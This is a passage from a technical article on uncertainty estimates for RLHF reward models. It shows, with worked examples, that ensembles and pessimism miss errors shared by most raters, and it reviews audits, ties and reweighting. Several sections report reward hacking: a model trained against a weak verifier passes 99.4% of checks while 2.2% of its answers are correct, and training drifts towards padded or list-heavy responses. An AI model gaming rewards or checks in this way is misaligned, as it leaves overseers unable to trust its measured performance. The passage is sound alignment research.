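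The base model's influence on the reward model seems to fade as comparisons accumulate, though Christian and colleagues' results suggest that this can take 100,000 pairs or more for a single contrast in values. If the comparisons don't distinguish between two responses, the base model's leanings may determine which one scores higher, however many comparisons there are.

A reward model's scores alone aren't enough to identify the source of a bias. A model that prefers a confident wrong answer to a hedged correct one may have learned this preference from raters who missed the error, or from accurate labels on data in which confident answers were usually right. It may also have had it before training on the ratings.

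## Can uncertainty estimates detect errors that raters share?

Uncertainty estimates mostly can't detect errors that raters share. The usual estimates of a reward model's epistemic uncertainty shrink as labels accumulate, whether the labels are right or wrong. They can show developers where a reward model's scores are unreliable for lack of data. But where data is dense and most raters make the same mistake, the estimated uncertainty will be low.

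### Disagreement among several reward models

The most common method is to train several reward models on the same comparisons. The models, together called an ensemble, differ only in details that shouldn't matter, such as their random starting values or the order of the data. With $K$ models, *RewardUQ* takes the average of their scores as the ensemble's score and the standard deviation as its uncertainty:

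$$\bar r(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(x,y), \qquad u(x,y) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(x,y) - \bar r(x,y)\big)^2}$$

Suppose three models score one response 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and another −0.5, 1.1 and 2.7. Both average 1.1, but the uncertainty is 0.1 for the first and 1.6 for the second. The training data apparently determines the first score, while the models had to extrapolate for the second and did so differently.

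The standard deviation can also be large because one model scores every response higher than another does. Only the differences between scores for the same prompt are meaningful, so two models could give identical comparisons with scores five points apart. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this with a small penalty that keeps the two scores in each training pair centred on zero. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty.

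Training many full-sized models is expensive. A cheaper version in *RewardUQ* keeps one language model fixed and trains 20 small networks on its features.

### A Bayesian linear head

A Bayesian linear head gives an uncertainty estimate from a single reward model. The language model stays fixed, and the score is a weighted sum $\theta^\top z$ of the features $z$ just before its last layer. Before training, each weight in $\theta$ has a normal distribution around zero with variance $1/\lambda$. After fitting the weights to the comparisons, one approximates the range of weights that remain plausible by a normal distribution around the fitted values, with covariance $H^{-1}$. The uncertainty of a score is then

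$$u(z) = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum_i w_i\, \delta_i \delta_i^\top.$$

Here $\delta_i$ is again the feature difference of training pair $i$, and $\delta_i\delta_i^\top$ is its outer product. The factor $w_i$ is largest when the model scores the two responses in the pair equally. It would need recalculating after every update because it depends on the fitted weights, and *RewardUQ* leaves it out. $H$ is then the matrix $S$ used to measure data density by direction, so this uncertainty estimate is itself a measure of density.

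Applying the formula to a single response can be misleading. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, two responses have the features $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$, and every training pair differs only in the second feature. The data contains no information about the first feature, so the uncertainty of either response grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches zero. But the first feature can't affect which response is better, because both responses have the same value for it. Zhu and colleagues avoid the problem by subtracting the features of a reference response from those of each response, and they suggest using the most common features in the data as the reference.

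An invented example shows the whole calculation. A chatbot answers questions about medicines, and its responses have two features, measured relative to an ordinary response that includes the necessary warnings. The first is 1 if the response leaves out a warning that the reader needs, and the second is 1 if it corrects a wrong dose in the user's question. The training data has 399 pairs that differ only in the warning and three that differ only in the correction. With $\lambda = 1$ and the factors $w_i$ left out,

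$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 400 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad u(1,0) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{400}} = 0.05, \qquad u(0,1) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{4}} = 0.5.$$

Suppose that raters chose the response without the warning in 259 of the 399 pairs, perhaps because it sounded more confident, and chose the response with the corrected dose in all three of the other pairs. The fitted scores are 0.61 for leaving out the warning and 0.88 for correcting the dose. The reward model is wrong about the warning, but its uncertainty about the warning is a tenth of its uncertainty about the dose.

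### Reversing the labels

Suppose someone reverses every label, so that each rejected response becomes the preferred one. Each difference $\delta_i$ then changes sign, but

$$(-\delta_i)(-\delta_i)^\top = \delta_i\delta_i^\top,$$

so $H$ stays the same, and so does the uncertainty of every response. In the medicine example, the fitted scores would change to −0.61 and −0.88, while the uncertainties would still be 0.05 and 0.5. Since each pair adds its own outer product, reversing only some of the labels would not change $H$ either. The estimate measures coverage and carries no information about whether the labels are right.

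Restoring the factors $w_i$ changes the uncertainties in the example to about 0.10 and 0.79, but the conclusion is the same. Reversing every label changes the fitted weights from $\theta$ to $-\theta$ but leaves each product $\theta^\top\delta_i$ unchanged, and $w_i$ depends only on that product. More generally, $w_i = \hat p(1-\hat p)$, where $\hat p$ is the share of raters that the model predicts will choose a given response in the pair. A split of 80 to 20 gives 0.16 whichever side is right. The full formula can therefore reflect how divided the raters are, but not which of them are mistaken.

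These results assume fixed features. If developers also train the rest of the language model, the labels affect the features and so can affect $H$, but nothing in the formula makes the uncertainty rise when labels are wrong.

A similar argument applies to ensembles. If a reward model $r$ fits the original labels, then $-r$ fits the reversed labels equally well. The small networks in *RewardUQ* start from random weights that are as likely to be positive as negative. Training them on reversed labels should therefore produce an ensemble whose scores have the opposite sign but the same spread.

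An ensemble's members learn from the labels, so their disagreement could help locate errors when only some labels are wrong. If wrong labels in one region conflict with right labels on similar pairs, the members may resolve the conflict in different ways and disagree there. This becomes less likely as more labels with the same mistake accumulate.

Suppose that 80% of raters prefer the worse of two responses, and each member of the ensemble learns from its own random resample of $n$ labels. The members estimate the score gap at about 1.39 in favour of the worse response, and the standard deviation of their estimates is roughly

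$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n \times 0.8 \times 0.2}}.$$

That is 0.5 with 25 labels, 0.125 with 400 and 0.025 with 10,000. The figures would be the same if the 80% were right.

### Do the estimates track error?

Even where raters are right, uncertainty estimates have been only a rough guide to error. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained ensembles on Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons of summaries. They first tested whether disagreement within the ensemble could help choose which pairs to label. They repeatedly drew 16 pairs at random and picked the one with the most disagreement, until they had 4,096 labels. The resulting reward models were no more accurate than models trained on randomly chosen pairs.

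To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained one model on all the human labels and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They used this model to label a smaller set of pairs, trained ensembles on those labels, and compared each ensemble's disagreement with its actual error. The rank correlation was 0.25 for ensembles of three models and highest, at 0.36, for ensembles of 42, where disagreement explained about 13% of the variation in error.

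Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble's members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained language model. Their test also could not have detected a mistake that raters share. The model they treated as ground truth had learned from those raters, so an ensemble that reproduced a shared mistake would have counted as accurate.

More recent models also disagree. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models trained on the same data gave different scores to the same prompt–response pairs in RewardBench. The paper attributes this to limited data and randomness in training, neither of which depends on whether the raters were right.

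*RewardUQ* compares four methods: the 20 small networks, a Bayesian linear head, an ensemble that adapts all the layers of the language model, and dropout, which randomly switches off some features and measures how much the scores change. The models had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and the three training sets had about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs. The study counts a prediction as confident if the plausible ranges of the two responses' scores don't overlap. It then rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones:

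$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{confident and correct}}{a + 0.2\,(1-a)} - \frac{\text{confident and wrong}}{(1-a) + 0.2\,a}$$

Here $a$ is accuracy, and the numerators are shares of all pairs.

The Bayesian linear head did best in most settings, but the small networks beat it when the training data was UltraFeedback. The size of the language model and its earlier training mattered most. Methods that kept the language model fixed did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

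A good result in this comparison depends on the test labels being right. Suppose a model matches the labels on 80 of 100 pairs and is confident about 60, of which it matches 56. Its score is 0.56. If an expert then finds that the labels were wrong on ten of those 56 pairs, the same predictions score 0.29. RewardBench has its own labels, so the test could in principle penalise mistakes the model learned from the training raters, but the study doesn't separate those mistakes from others.

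### Errors that all the models share

To make ensembles more varied, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models with different random seeds at each of three sizes, then turned each one into five reward models per task. On familiar preference data, the 25 reward models for each task and size were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, their picks differed more than half the time.

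Combining reward models with different pretraining worked best. With the largest reward models, the summaries these ensembles selected beat the original system's output 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared their pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. A still larger reward model trained on the same data judged the summaries, so it could share the smaller models' errors. But ensembles also did better than single reward models when the judge was a separate language model that had not been trained on the preference data.

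Ensembles of reward models still failed when all their members made the same error. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot to score highly with an ensemble, the share of its responses formatted as lists rose to about 50%. In the preference data, lists made up about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses. Raters had shown no clear preference for lists, so the error seems to have come from the reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushed the chatbot's responses far from the preference data, where all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong way.

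Two other failures began with raters' slight preferences for longer summaries and for summaries that copied more of the original post. After training with an ensemble, the summaries were twice as long, and the longest sequence of characters they shared with the post had also doubled in length.

Raters' preference for copied text may be an example of a shared error. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and produced a system that just copied the opening sentences. The researchers on that project thought raters under time pressure had used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Nothing in such labels would make the models in an ensemble disagree about copying.

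### Pessimism and its guarantee

Developers often use uncertainty estimates to make a reward model pessimistic. Pessimism lowers each score according to its uncertainty, for example by using

$$r_{\text{low}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - k\,u(x,y)$$

with some multiplier $k$. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies this rule to best-of-N sampling. The method is meant for reward models whose scores are close to the true reward only on typical responses. Shared rater error is a problem because scores can be wrong on typical responses too.

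The best-known guarantee for pessimism comes from Zhu and colleagues. Their method fits the weights $\theta$, finds all the weights that are still plausible given the data, and judges each way of responding by the least favourable of these. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, this amounts to subtracting a multiple of the Bayesian head's uncertainty, averaged over prompts. The resulting responses fall short of the best possible ones by at most

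$$C\,\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\varepsilon)}{\gamma^2 n} + \lambda B^2}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{\Delta^\top(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta}$$

with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Here $n$ is the number of comparisons, $d$ the number of features and $\Sigma$ the average outer product of the training differences. $B$ limits the size of the true weights, $\gamma$ depends on the range of possible scores, and $C$ is a constant. The vector $\Delta$ is the average difference in features between the best responses and the reference response.

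The second square root is small if the training pairs cover the direction in which the best responses differ from the reference. The data doesn't need to cover bad responses well, because the penalty makes the system unlikely to choose them when it has little evidence about them. Without pessimism, a response that appears in few comparisons can get a high score by luck. Zhu and colleagues constructed a case with four possible responses in which the ordinary method loses at least 0.1 points of reward on average, however many comparisons there are. The pessimistic method's loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

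The theorem assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula applied to that reward. Errors that raters share break the second assumption. If raters instead follow the formula with a mistaken reward, the theorem holds for that reward and guarantees responses close to the best by the raters' mistaken standard.

Ensembles can be pessimistic in several ways. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used either the lowest score in the ensemble or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that both rules are related to a single formula:

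$$r_{\text{low}} = -\beta \log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-r_k/\beta}\right)$$

The result approaches the average score as $\beta$ grows and the lowest score as $\beta$ approaches zero. If the scores are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the corresponding formula for the full distribution gives exactly $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$.

Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 2 and the other two give it −2. The average is 1.2, the lowest score is −2, and the formula with $\beta = 1$ gives −0.46, so two low scores are enough to make the response unattractive. If all ten models give it a score of 2, the formula gives 2 for every value of $\beta$. When every model has learned the same mistake, no rule for combining the scores can make up for the missing disagreement. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that pessimism is only as informative as the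 distribution of scores behind it.

### When pessimism favours the wrong response

Suppose the chatbot in the medicine example can give either a response that leaves out the needed warning or one that corrects the wrong dose. Pessimism makes the system choose the worse one.

| Response | Score | Uncertainty | Pessimistic score ($k = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the warning | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
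| Corrects the dose | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The response that corrects the dose has the higher ordinary score, but the one that leaves out the warning has the higher pessimistic score, because 399 comparisons support it and only three support the other response. Any multiplier above 0.6 produces this reversal. A system trained on the pessimistic scores would learn to leave out warnings, and the uncertainty estimate would not alert its developers to the problem.

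Pessimism, which penalizes responses for uncertainty in their estimated reward, can favor a response that most raters overrate when data is dense around it and thin around a better alternative. If data were equally dense around both, the penalties would be about equal and would not change which response won. If data were thinner around the overrated response, pessimism would help.

### What pessimism protects against

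Thin data also causes errors, and pessimism makes a system less likely to exploit them. Training a language model against a reward model is in effect a search for high scores, including accidental ones, and the search is likely to find those among unfamiliar responses.

Coste and colleagues provided early evidence using Gao and colleagues' design, in which a large reward model stands in for the raters. With best-of-N sampling from up to 12,500 responses, ensembles of five improved the final result by up to about 30% over single reward models. When the researchers reversed 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement among raters, the improvement was up to about 75%. With these noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's scores eventually led to worse responses as N increased, while the two pessimistic rules did not. But the reversed labels imitated random rater error, so the result doesn't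 show that pessimism protects against mistakes most raters share.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a single unreliable score can distort training. In its example, a language model writes four responses to a request for a brief, practical tip. A concise, useful response scores 8, while a long one full of bold text and buzzwords scores 20. GRPO, a widely used training method, subtracts the group's average, here 9, from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The concise response gets −0.15 and the padded one +1.66, so training discourages the better response.

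Pan and colleagues have the reward model predict a range of plausible rewards instead of a single score. The range is wider for responses where training data is sparse, and responses with wide ranges have less influence on training. They report less reward hacking (exploiting errors in the scores) and better responses on three preference datasets.

However, they set the width of the ranges using held-out rewards from the same distribution as the training data. This guarantees that a range will usually contain the reward the data would assign, which may differ from the response's true quality. If raters often gave high marks to padded responses, a padded response would not be unusual, and its range could be narrow.

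The largest reported benefit comes from simulations that don't involve language. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) combined disagreement among an ensemble's value estimates with disagreement among simulated annotators. Agents that gave less weight to rewards with high disagreement had up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking in control tasks and simple grid worlds. They still had almost no safety violations when the annotations contained 10% to 30% random noise.

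Singha explicitly bases the method on the assumption that the expected gap between the learned and the true reward is bounded above by a function that increases with both kinds of disagreement. Shared rater error can violate this assumption, because when nearly all annotators make the same mistake and the data is plentiful, both kinds of disagreement are small but the gap may be large.

Uncertainty estimates can also guide which new labels to collect. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) choose the comparisons expected to be most informative about the reward model's parameters. In control tasks, their method needed no more labels than four other Bayesian methods, and sometimes fewer. Their stated goal is to learn the annotator's own reward function, so the method is designed to reduce uncertainty about the annotator's preferences,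 not to detect the annotator's mistakes.

In the medicine example, such a method would collect more comparisons about correcting doses. Another 96 would reduce the uncertainty from 0.5 to 0.1. If raters chose the corrected dose in 90% of all 99 comparisons, its score would rise to about 2.0, and the system would choose it even with pessimism. But the response without the warning would still score higher than the ordinary response with it. The uncertainty for that comparison is only 0.05, so it would be among the last to be checked.

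## How can one test whether a densely covered region deserves trust?

Developers can test a region by drawing new pairs from it, getting reference labels for them, and comparing the reward model's choices with those labels and with raters' choices. If the model agrees with raters but often disagrees with the reference labels, it has probably learned a mistake that the raters share.

### The audit

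The auditor starts with pairs like those the reward model will judge in use, such as two responses from the current chatbot to a real prompt, and leaves out anything from the training data. The auditor then measures the data density around each pair, preferably by direction, and keeps the densest and sparsest fifths. Each group is split by a feature suspected of misleading raters, such as whether one response sounds clearly more confident than the other, which makes four cells. The auditor draws pairs at random from each cell and avoids repeating prompts, because 300 versions of the router question would reveal little about other questions.

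An ordinary rater and a more reliable source then label every pair. Neither should see the other's choice or the model's scores.

Here are invented results for 300 dense and 300 sparse pairs in which one response sounds more confident:

| | Dense region | Sparse region |
|---|---|---|
| Model agrees with raters | 85% | 68% |
| Model is correct | 55% | 66% |
| Raters are correct | 60% | 80% |
| Model and raters are both wrong | 35% | 11% |

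The model's choices in the dense region are little better than chance, even though its agreement with raters makes that region look far more trustworthy. The reason is in the last two rows. In the dense region, raters chose the wrong response in 120 pairs, and the model made the same choice in 105 of them. In the sparse region, it repeated 33 of their 60 mistakes. A model can't predict random slips, so most of the mistakes in the dense region must be ones that raters share.

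With $n$ pairs in a cell and correctness $c$, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{n}}.$$

With 300 pairs and 75% correctness, the margin of error is 4.9 percentage points. Halving it would take 1,200 pairs. In the invented audit, correctness differs by 11 points between the two regions, with a margin of error of about 8 points, so 300 pairs per cell are just enough to show that the dense region is worse.

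Once the auditor has the reference labels, they can also compare the reward model's accuracy on pairs where the better response has the suspected feature with its accuracy on pairs where the worse response has it. An overall average can hide a large gap between the two. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues report that their reward model was right on 90.5% of chat pairs when the correct response was more elaborate and 29.9% when the incorrect one was. The average, including pairs of equal style, was about 65%.

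But if the confident response is the worse one in only a fifth of the pairs, a cell of 300 contains 60 such cases, and the margin grows to 11 points. The auditor can then add pairs written for the purpose, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with 100 rewritten pairs for each feature. Testing five features one at a time takes at most 20 cells, or 6,000 reference labels, while testing every combination of the five would take 64 cells, or 19,200 labels.

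### Where reference labels come from

Reference labels don't have to be perfect. If they are right 90% of the time and their errors are random, the 11-point difference shrinks to about 9 points. Labels from a source that makes the same mistakes as the raters are much worse, because the audit would count the model's errors as correct.

Answer keys, software tests and other automatic checks are the obvious place to start, because a confident tone doesn't affect their results. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, found that they still make mistakes. On mathematics, programs that compare a final answer with a key almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject 7% to 14% of right ones, often because of notation or formatting. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of right answers. Software tests tend instead to accept wrong answers. For 28.5%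 of the programming tasks sampled in one study, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. The keys can also be wrong, as they are for about 11% of the problems in HumanEval, a well-known set of programming exercises.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of these errors matters more than their rate. They studied training, but the distinction also applies to audits. For example, a checker that rejects right answers in unusual formats would make a reward model that prefers standard formats look more correct than it is. Using a language model as the checker brings other problems. One such judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems, and another study found that the combined votes of nine leading models carried only about as much information as two independent votes.

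Experts with time and sources can judge responses that no program can check. Hosking and colleagues checked responses carefully and found many errors that crowdworkers had missed. But experts are expensive, and they can make the same mistakes as the raters if both follow the same guidelines.

Raters can also work with AI. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) tested this on 1,918 sentences that careful raters had already marked as accurate or inaccurate, taken from responses by Google's Gemini. An AI system searched the web, judged each sentence up to 50 times and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of verdicts that matched that one.

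| Source of the verdict | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One ordinary rater | 75.1% |
| Most common verdict of about five raters | 80.6% |
| AI with web search | 87.7% |
| AI, with raters deciding when its confidence was low | 89.3% |
| The same, with raters shown the AI's search results and quotations | 91.3% |

The AI's confidence was low on 280 sentences. It judged 60.5% of these correctly, and the raters' most common verdict was correct for 71.3%. The 91.3% in the last row implies that raters who saw the evidence were correct on about 85%. Jain and colleagues chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences they report results on, so the gains may be slightly overstated.

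Raters relied too much on the assistant when it showed its explanation, verdict and confidence as well as the evidence. As raters improved with practice, even evidence alone stopped helping and the more leading kinds of assistance began to do harm, so an auditor would have to keep measuring whether the assistance works. Under this scheme, nobody rechecks the sentences where the AI's confidence is high, and it was wrong on about 125 of them. If a reward model built from a similar language model makes the same errors, the audit will miss them.

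Users' votes are plentiful but a poor substitute for reference labels. In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025) used ratings from Chatbot Arena to correct five reward models that overrated one chatbot's responses. Average accuracy on RM-Bench rose by 0.74 points. All five models improved on pairs in which the correct response was more elaborate, but three got worse when the incorrect response was more elaborate. Correcting the models towards users' votes may therefore have made some of them rely more on style.

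### Why the training record is not enough

Analysing the training data more closely would be an easier way to find shared mistakes, but it may not work. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) studied a related kind of training, where a program called a verifier accepts or rejects each response and the language model learns to produce responses that pass. They proved that if the verifier accepts every correct response and some wrong ones, the training record cannot show which accepted responses are wrong, even though it contains every prompt, response and verdict, as well as the model's parameters at each step.

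Training depends only on the verdicts, so changing which accepted responses are really correct, without changing the verdicts, would leave the record the same. A test that uses only the record must therefore report errors as often when every accepted response is correct as when many are wrong. Even knowing that some are wrong doesn't reveal which ones. For any accepted response and any detection method, there is a possible set of correct responses that fits the record and makes the method wrong about that response at least half the time. The record also can't guarantee a way to reduce the errors without losing correct responses.

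Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to a rule, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers then audited accepted responses to see whether they were really correct and used the results to adjust the training. Correctness rose to 97.2% when they audited every accepted response and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter.

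The same argument applies to preference data, with raters' choices in place of verdicts. As with Goodin and Estlund's divided electorate, one can't tell from the votes alone which side is right. Developers may know that raters are good at some task, or the underlying language model may have learned the relevant facts from ordinary text. But that knowledge comes from outside the preference labels, and someone still has to check that it is right.

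### Counterfactual pairs

When an audit finds that a feature misleads the reward model, developers can add training pairs that penalise the feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response had the feature and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected one. The new pairs teach the model to prefer the originally preferred response over the altered one. The researchers also added ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena to keep the training data from becoming too unusual.

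The reward models' average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Disagreement dropped by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. These rises are small for tests of 100 pairs per feature, but they are plausible because the original models favored lists about as much as people did and flattery somewhat less, so further penalties would move the models away from human preferences.

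This method assumes the original labels are right. If raters chose a confident wrong response over a plain correct one, the method repeats their mistake by adding jargon to the correct response and labeling it as rejected again. The improvement is also only in agreement with people, because it was measured against majority human judgments.

### Ties

One can also train the reward model to ignore a misleading feature. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) do this in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* by adding ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in that feature. They pick the winner of each tie at random. If the model scores both responses equally, its average loss on a tie is 0.69. If it scores either response two points higher, the average loss rises to 1.13. The loss over many ties is therefore lowest when the model gives the feature no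 weight.

Moya and colleagues analyse a simplified version of direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model but uses the same kind of logistic loss. They show that the model relies on a misleading feature if the preferred responses have more of it on average, or if it varies together with real quality. More data with the same pattern doesn't remove this reliance. If a share $\alpha$ of the training pairs is ordinary and the rest are ties, then, when score gaps are small and the features vary evenly, ties reduce the weight on misleading features to at most

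$$\frac{\alpha v}{\alpha v + (1-\alpha)\,v_{\text{tie}}}$$

of its former size. Here $v$ and $v_{\text{tie}}$ measure how much the features differ within ordinary pairs and within ties. If a quarter of the pairs are ties and $v_{\text{tie}}$ is five times $v$, the weight falls to at most 37.5%.

One experiment used invented hotels to compare ordinary training with training that included ties. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better, while irrelevant details such as lobby size correlated with quality in the training data. When the test reversed that correlation, the model with ordinary training picked the better hotel 64.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for the model trained with ties. Accuracy on familiar data stayed at about 92%. In a simulation with a small neural network, ties had little visible effect when data was scarce. As the data grew, accuracy kept improving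 with ties after it had levelled off with ordinary training.

The choice of ties also matters. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) train a model without ties, then pick the ties whose two items it scores most differently. On a similar hotel task, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy when the pattern was reversed, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. On a second task, where emojis were the misleading feature, the chosen ties gave 68.4% and random ties 59.3%.

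In all these tests, the researchers knew which features were irrelevant. With real responses, somebody has to judge that the two are equally good. In the discussion of *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the first paper, one participant accepts that ties can't make a model better than that judgement.

Ties also can't reverse a shared mistake. Suppose that 60% of 10,000 labels favour the more confident response, and that tone is the only difference the model can detect. Adding 10,000 ties, each counted as half a label for each response, lowers the share to 55%, and no number of ties can bring it below 50%. If the confident response is usually worse, the model can learn this only from labels that favour the other one.

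### Reweighting the training data

Developers can also use a modest set of reference labels to decide how much weight to give each existing training pair. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues estimated how increasing the weight of each of about 74,500 pairs would change the reward model's loss on three parts of RM-Bench. They then calculated weights that should improve results where style and correctness conflict and worsen them where style helps, and retrained the model. For the 5.3% of pairs with negative weights, they swapped the preferred and rejected responses.

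Accuracy rose by 14.2 points when the incorrect response was more elaborate and fell by 14.0 points when the correct response was more elaborate. Accuracy therefore became more even across the two cases but barely changed overall (−0.4 points). Accuracy at judging whether a chatbot should answer a harmless request fell from 96.3% to 52.2% when the helpful answer was the more elaborate response. Wang and colleagues traced much of the decline to about 2,100 training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal.

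A second version, with separate targets for each subject, gained 10.2 points on the hard pairs and 1.7 overall but lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2. RM-Bench was used both to set the weights and to measure the main results, so the loss on RewardBench 2 suggests that the weights may be fitted too closely to RM-Bench. Developers who reweight their data should hold back some reference labels for a final test.

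### Flagging suspect labels

One can also look for individual wrong labels, which none of these methods does. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, changing only the order of the data, and averaged their score gaps for each pair of responses. On about 25% of the training pairs, the average favoured the response the rater had rejected, even though the models had trained on the rater's label.

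Many of these labels do look wrong. The researchers sorted held-out pairs by average score gap and had GPT-4 label them again. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16.4% of the 500 pairs where the models' scores most strongly contradicted that label, and on 95.6% of the 500 where the scores most strongly supported it. A reward model trained only on the most strongly contradicted labels did worse than chance, and reversing those labels improved it.

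This method works when most labels of a given kind are right and the exceptions are slips. When most raters make the same mistake, it flags the correct labels instead. In the medicine example, 259 raters preferred the response without the needed warning and 140 preferred the one with it. All ten models would learn the majority's view, so the method would flag the 140 correct labels. Reversing them would make all 399 labels wrong and remove any record of the disagreement.

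### More labels or better ones?

When raters are usually right and make mistakes independently, a majority vote of a few ordinary raters may match an expert's label for less money. But paying for more votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong if most raters share a mistake.

Taking a majority vote often helps less than it would if raters made independent errors. If the raters in Jain and colleagues' experiment had made independent errors and found every sentence equally hard, the majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. It was right 80.6% of the time, so there must have been many sentences that most raters got wrong.

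The best choice also depends on the budget. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, trained a language model to classify short texts, using correct labels and cheaper ones from a much smaller model. They assumed a cheap label cost a tenth as much as a correct one and looked for the best mix at each budget.

| Budget, in correct labels | Best share of cheap labels | Accuracy |
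|---|---|---|
| 65 | 100% | 70% |
| 257 | 90% | 77% |
| 1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| 4,097 | 0% | 87% |

When money was short, the model learned more from many cheap labels than from a few good ones. Once it had learned what it could from the cheap labels, money was better spent on correct ones. Larger language models needed fewer correct labels to reach that point. The exact thresholds won't transfer to human preference data, because a small model makes different mistakes from a person. The cheap labels were also more accurate than chance, but raters' labels may not be where a mistake is common.

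An audit shows which situation applies by measuring how often the raters' labels are right on pairs that the model gets wrong. In the invented example, the model makes 102 errors in the sparse region, and raters labeled 69 of those pairs correctly, so more ordinary labels there could help a good deal. In the dense region it makes 135 errors, and raters labeled only 30 of those pairs correctly, so money for that region should go to reference labels.
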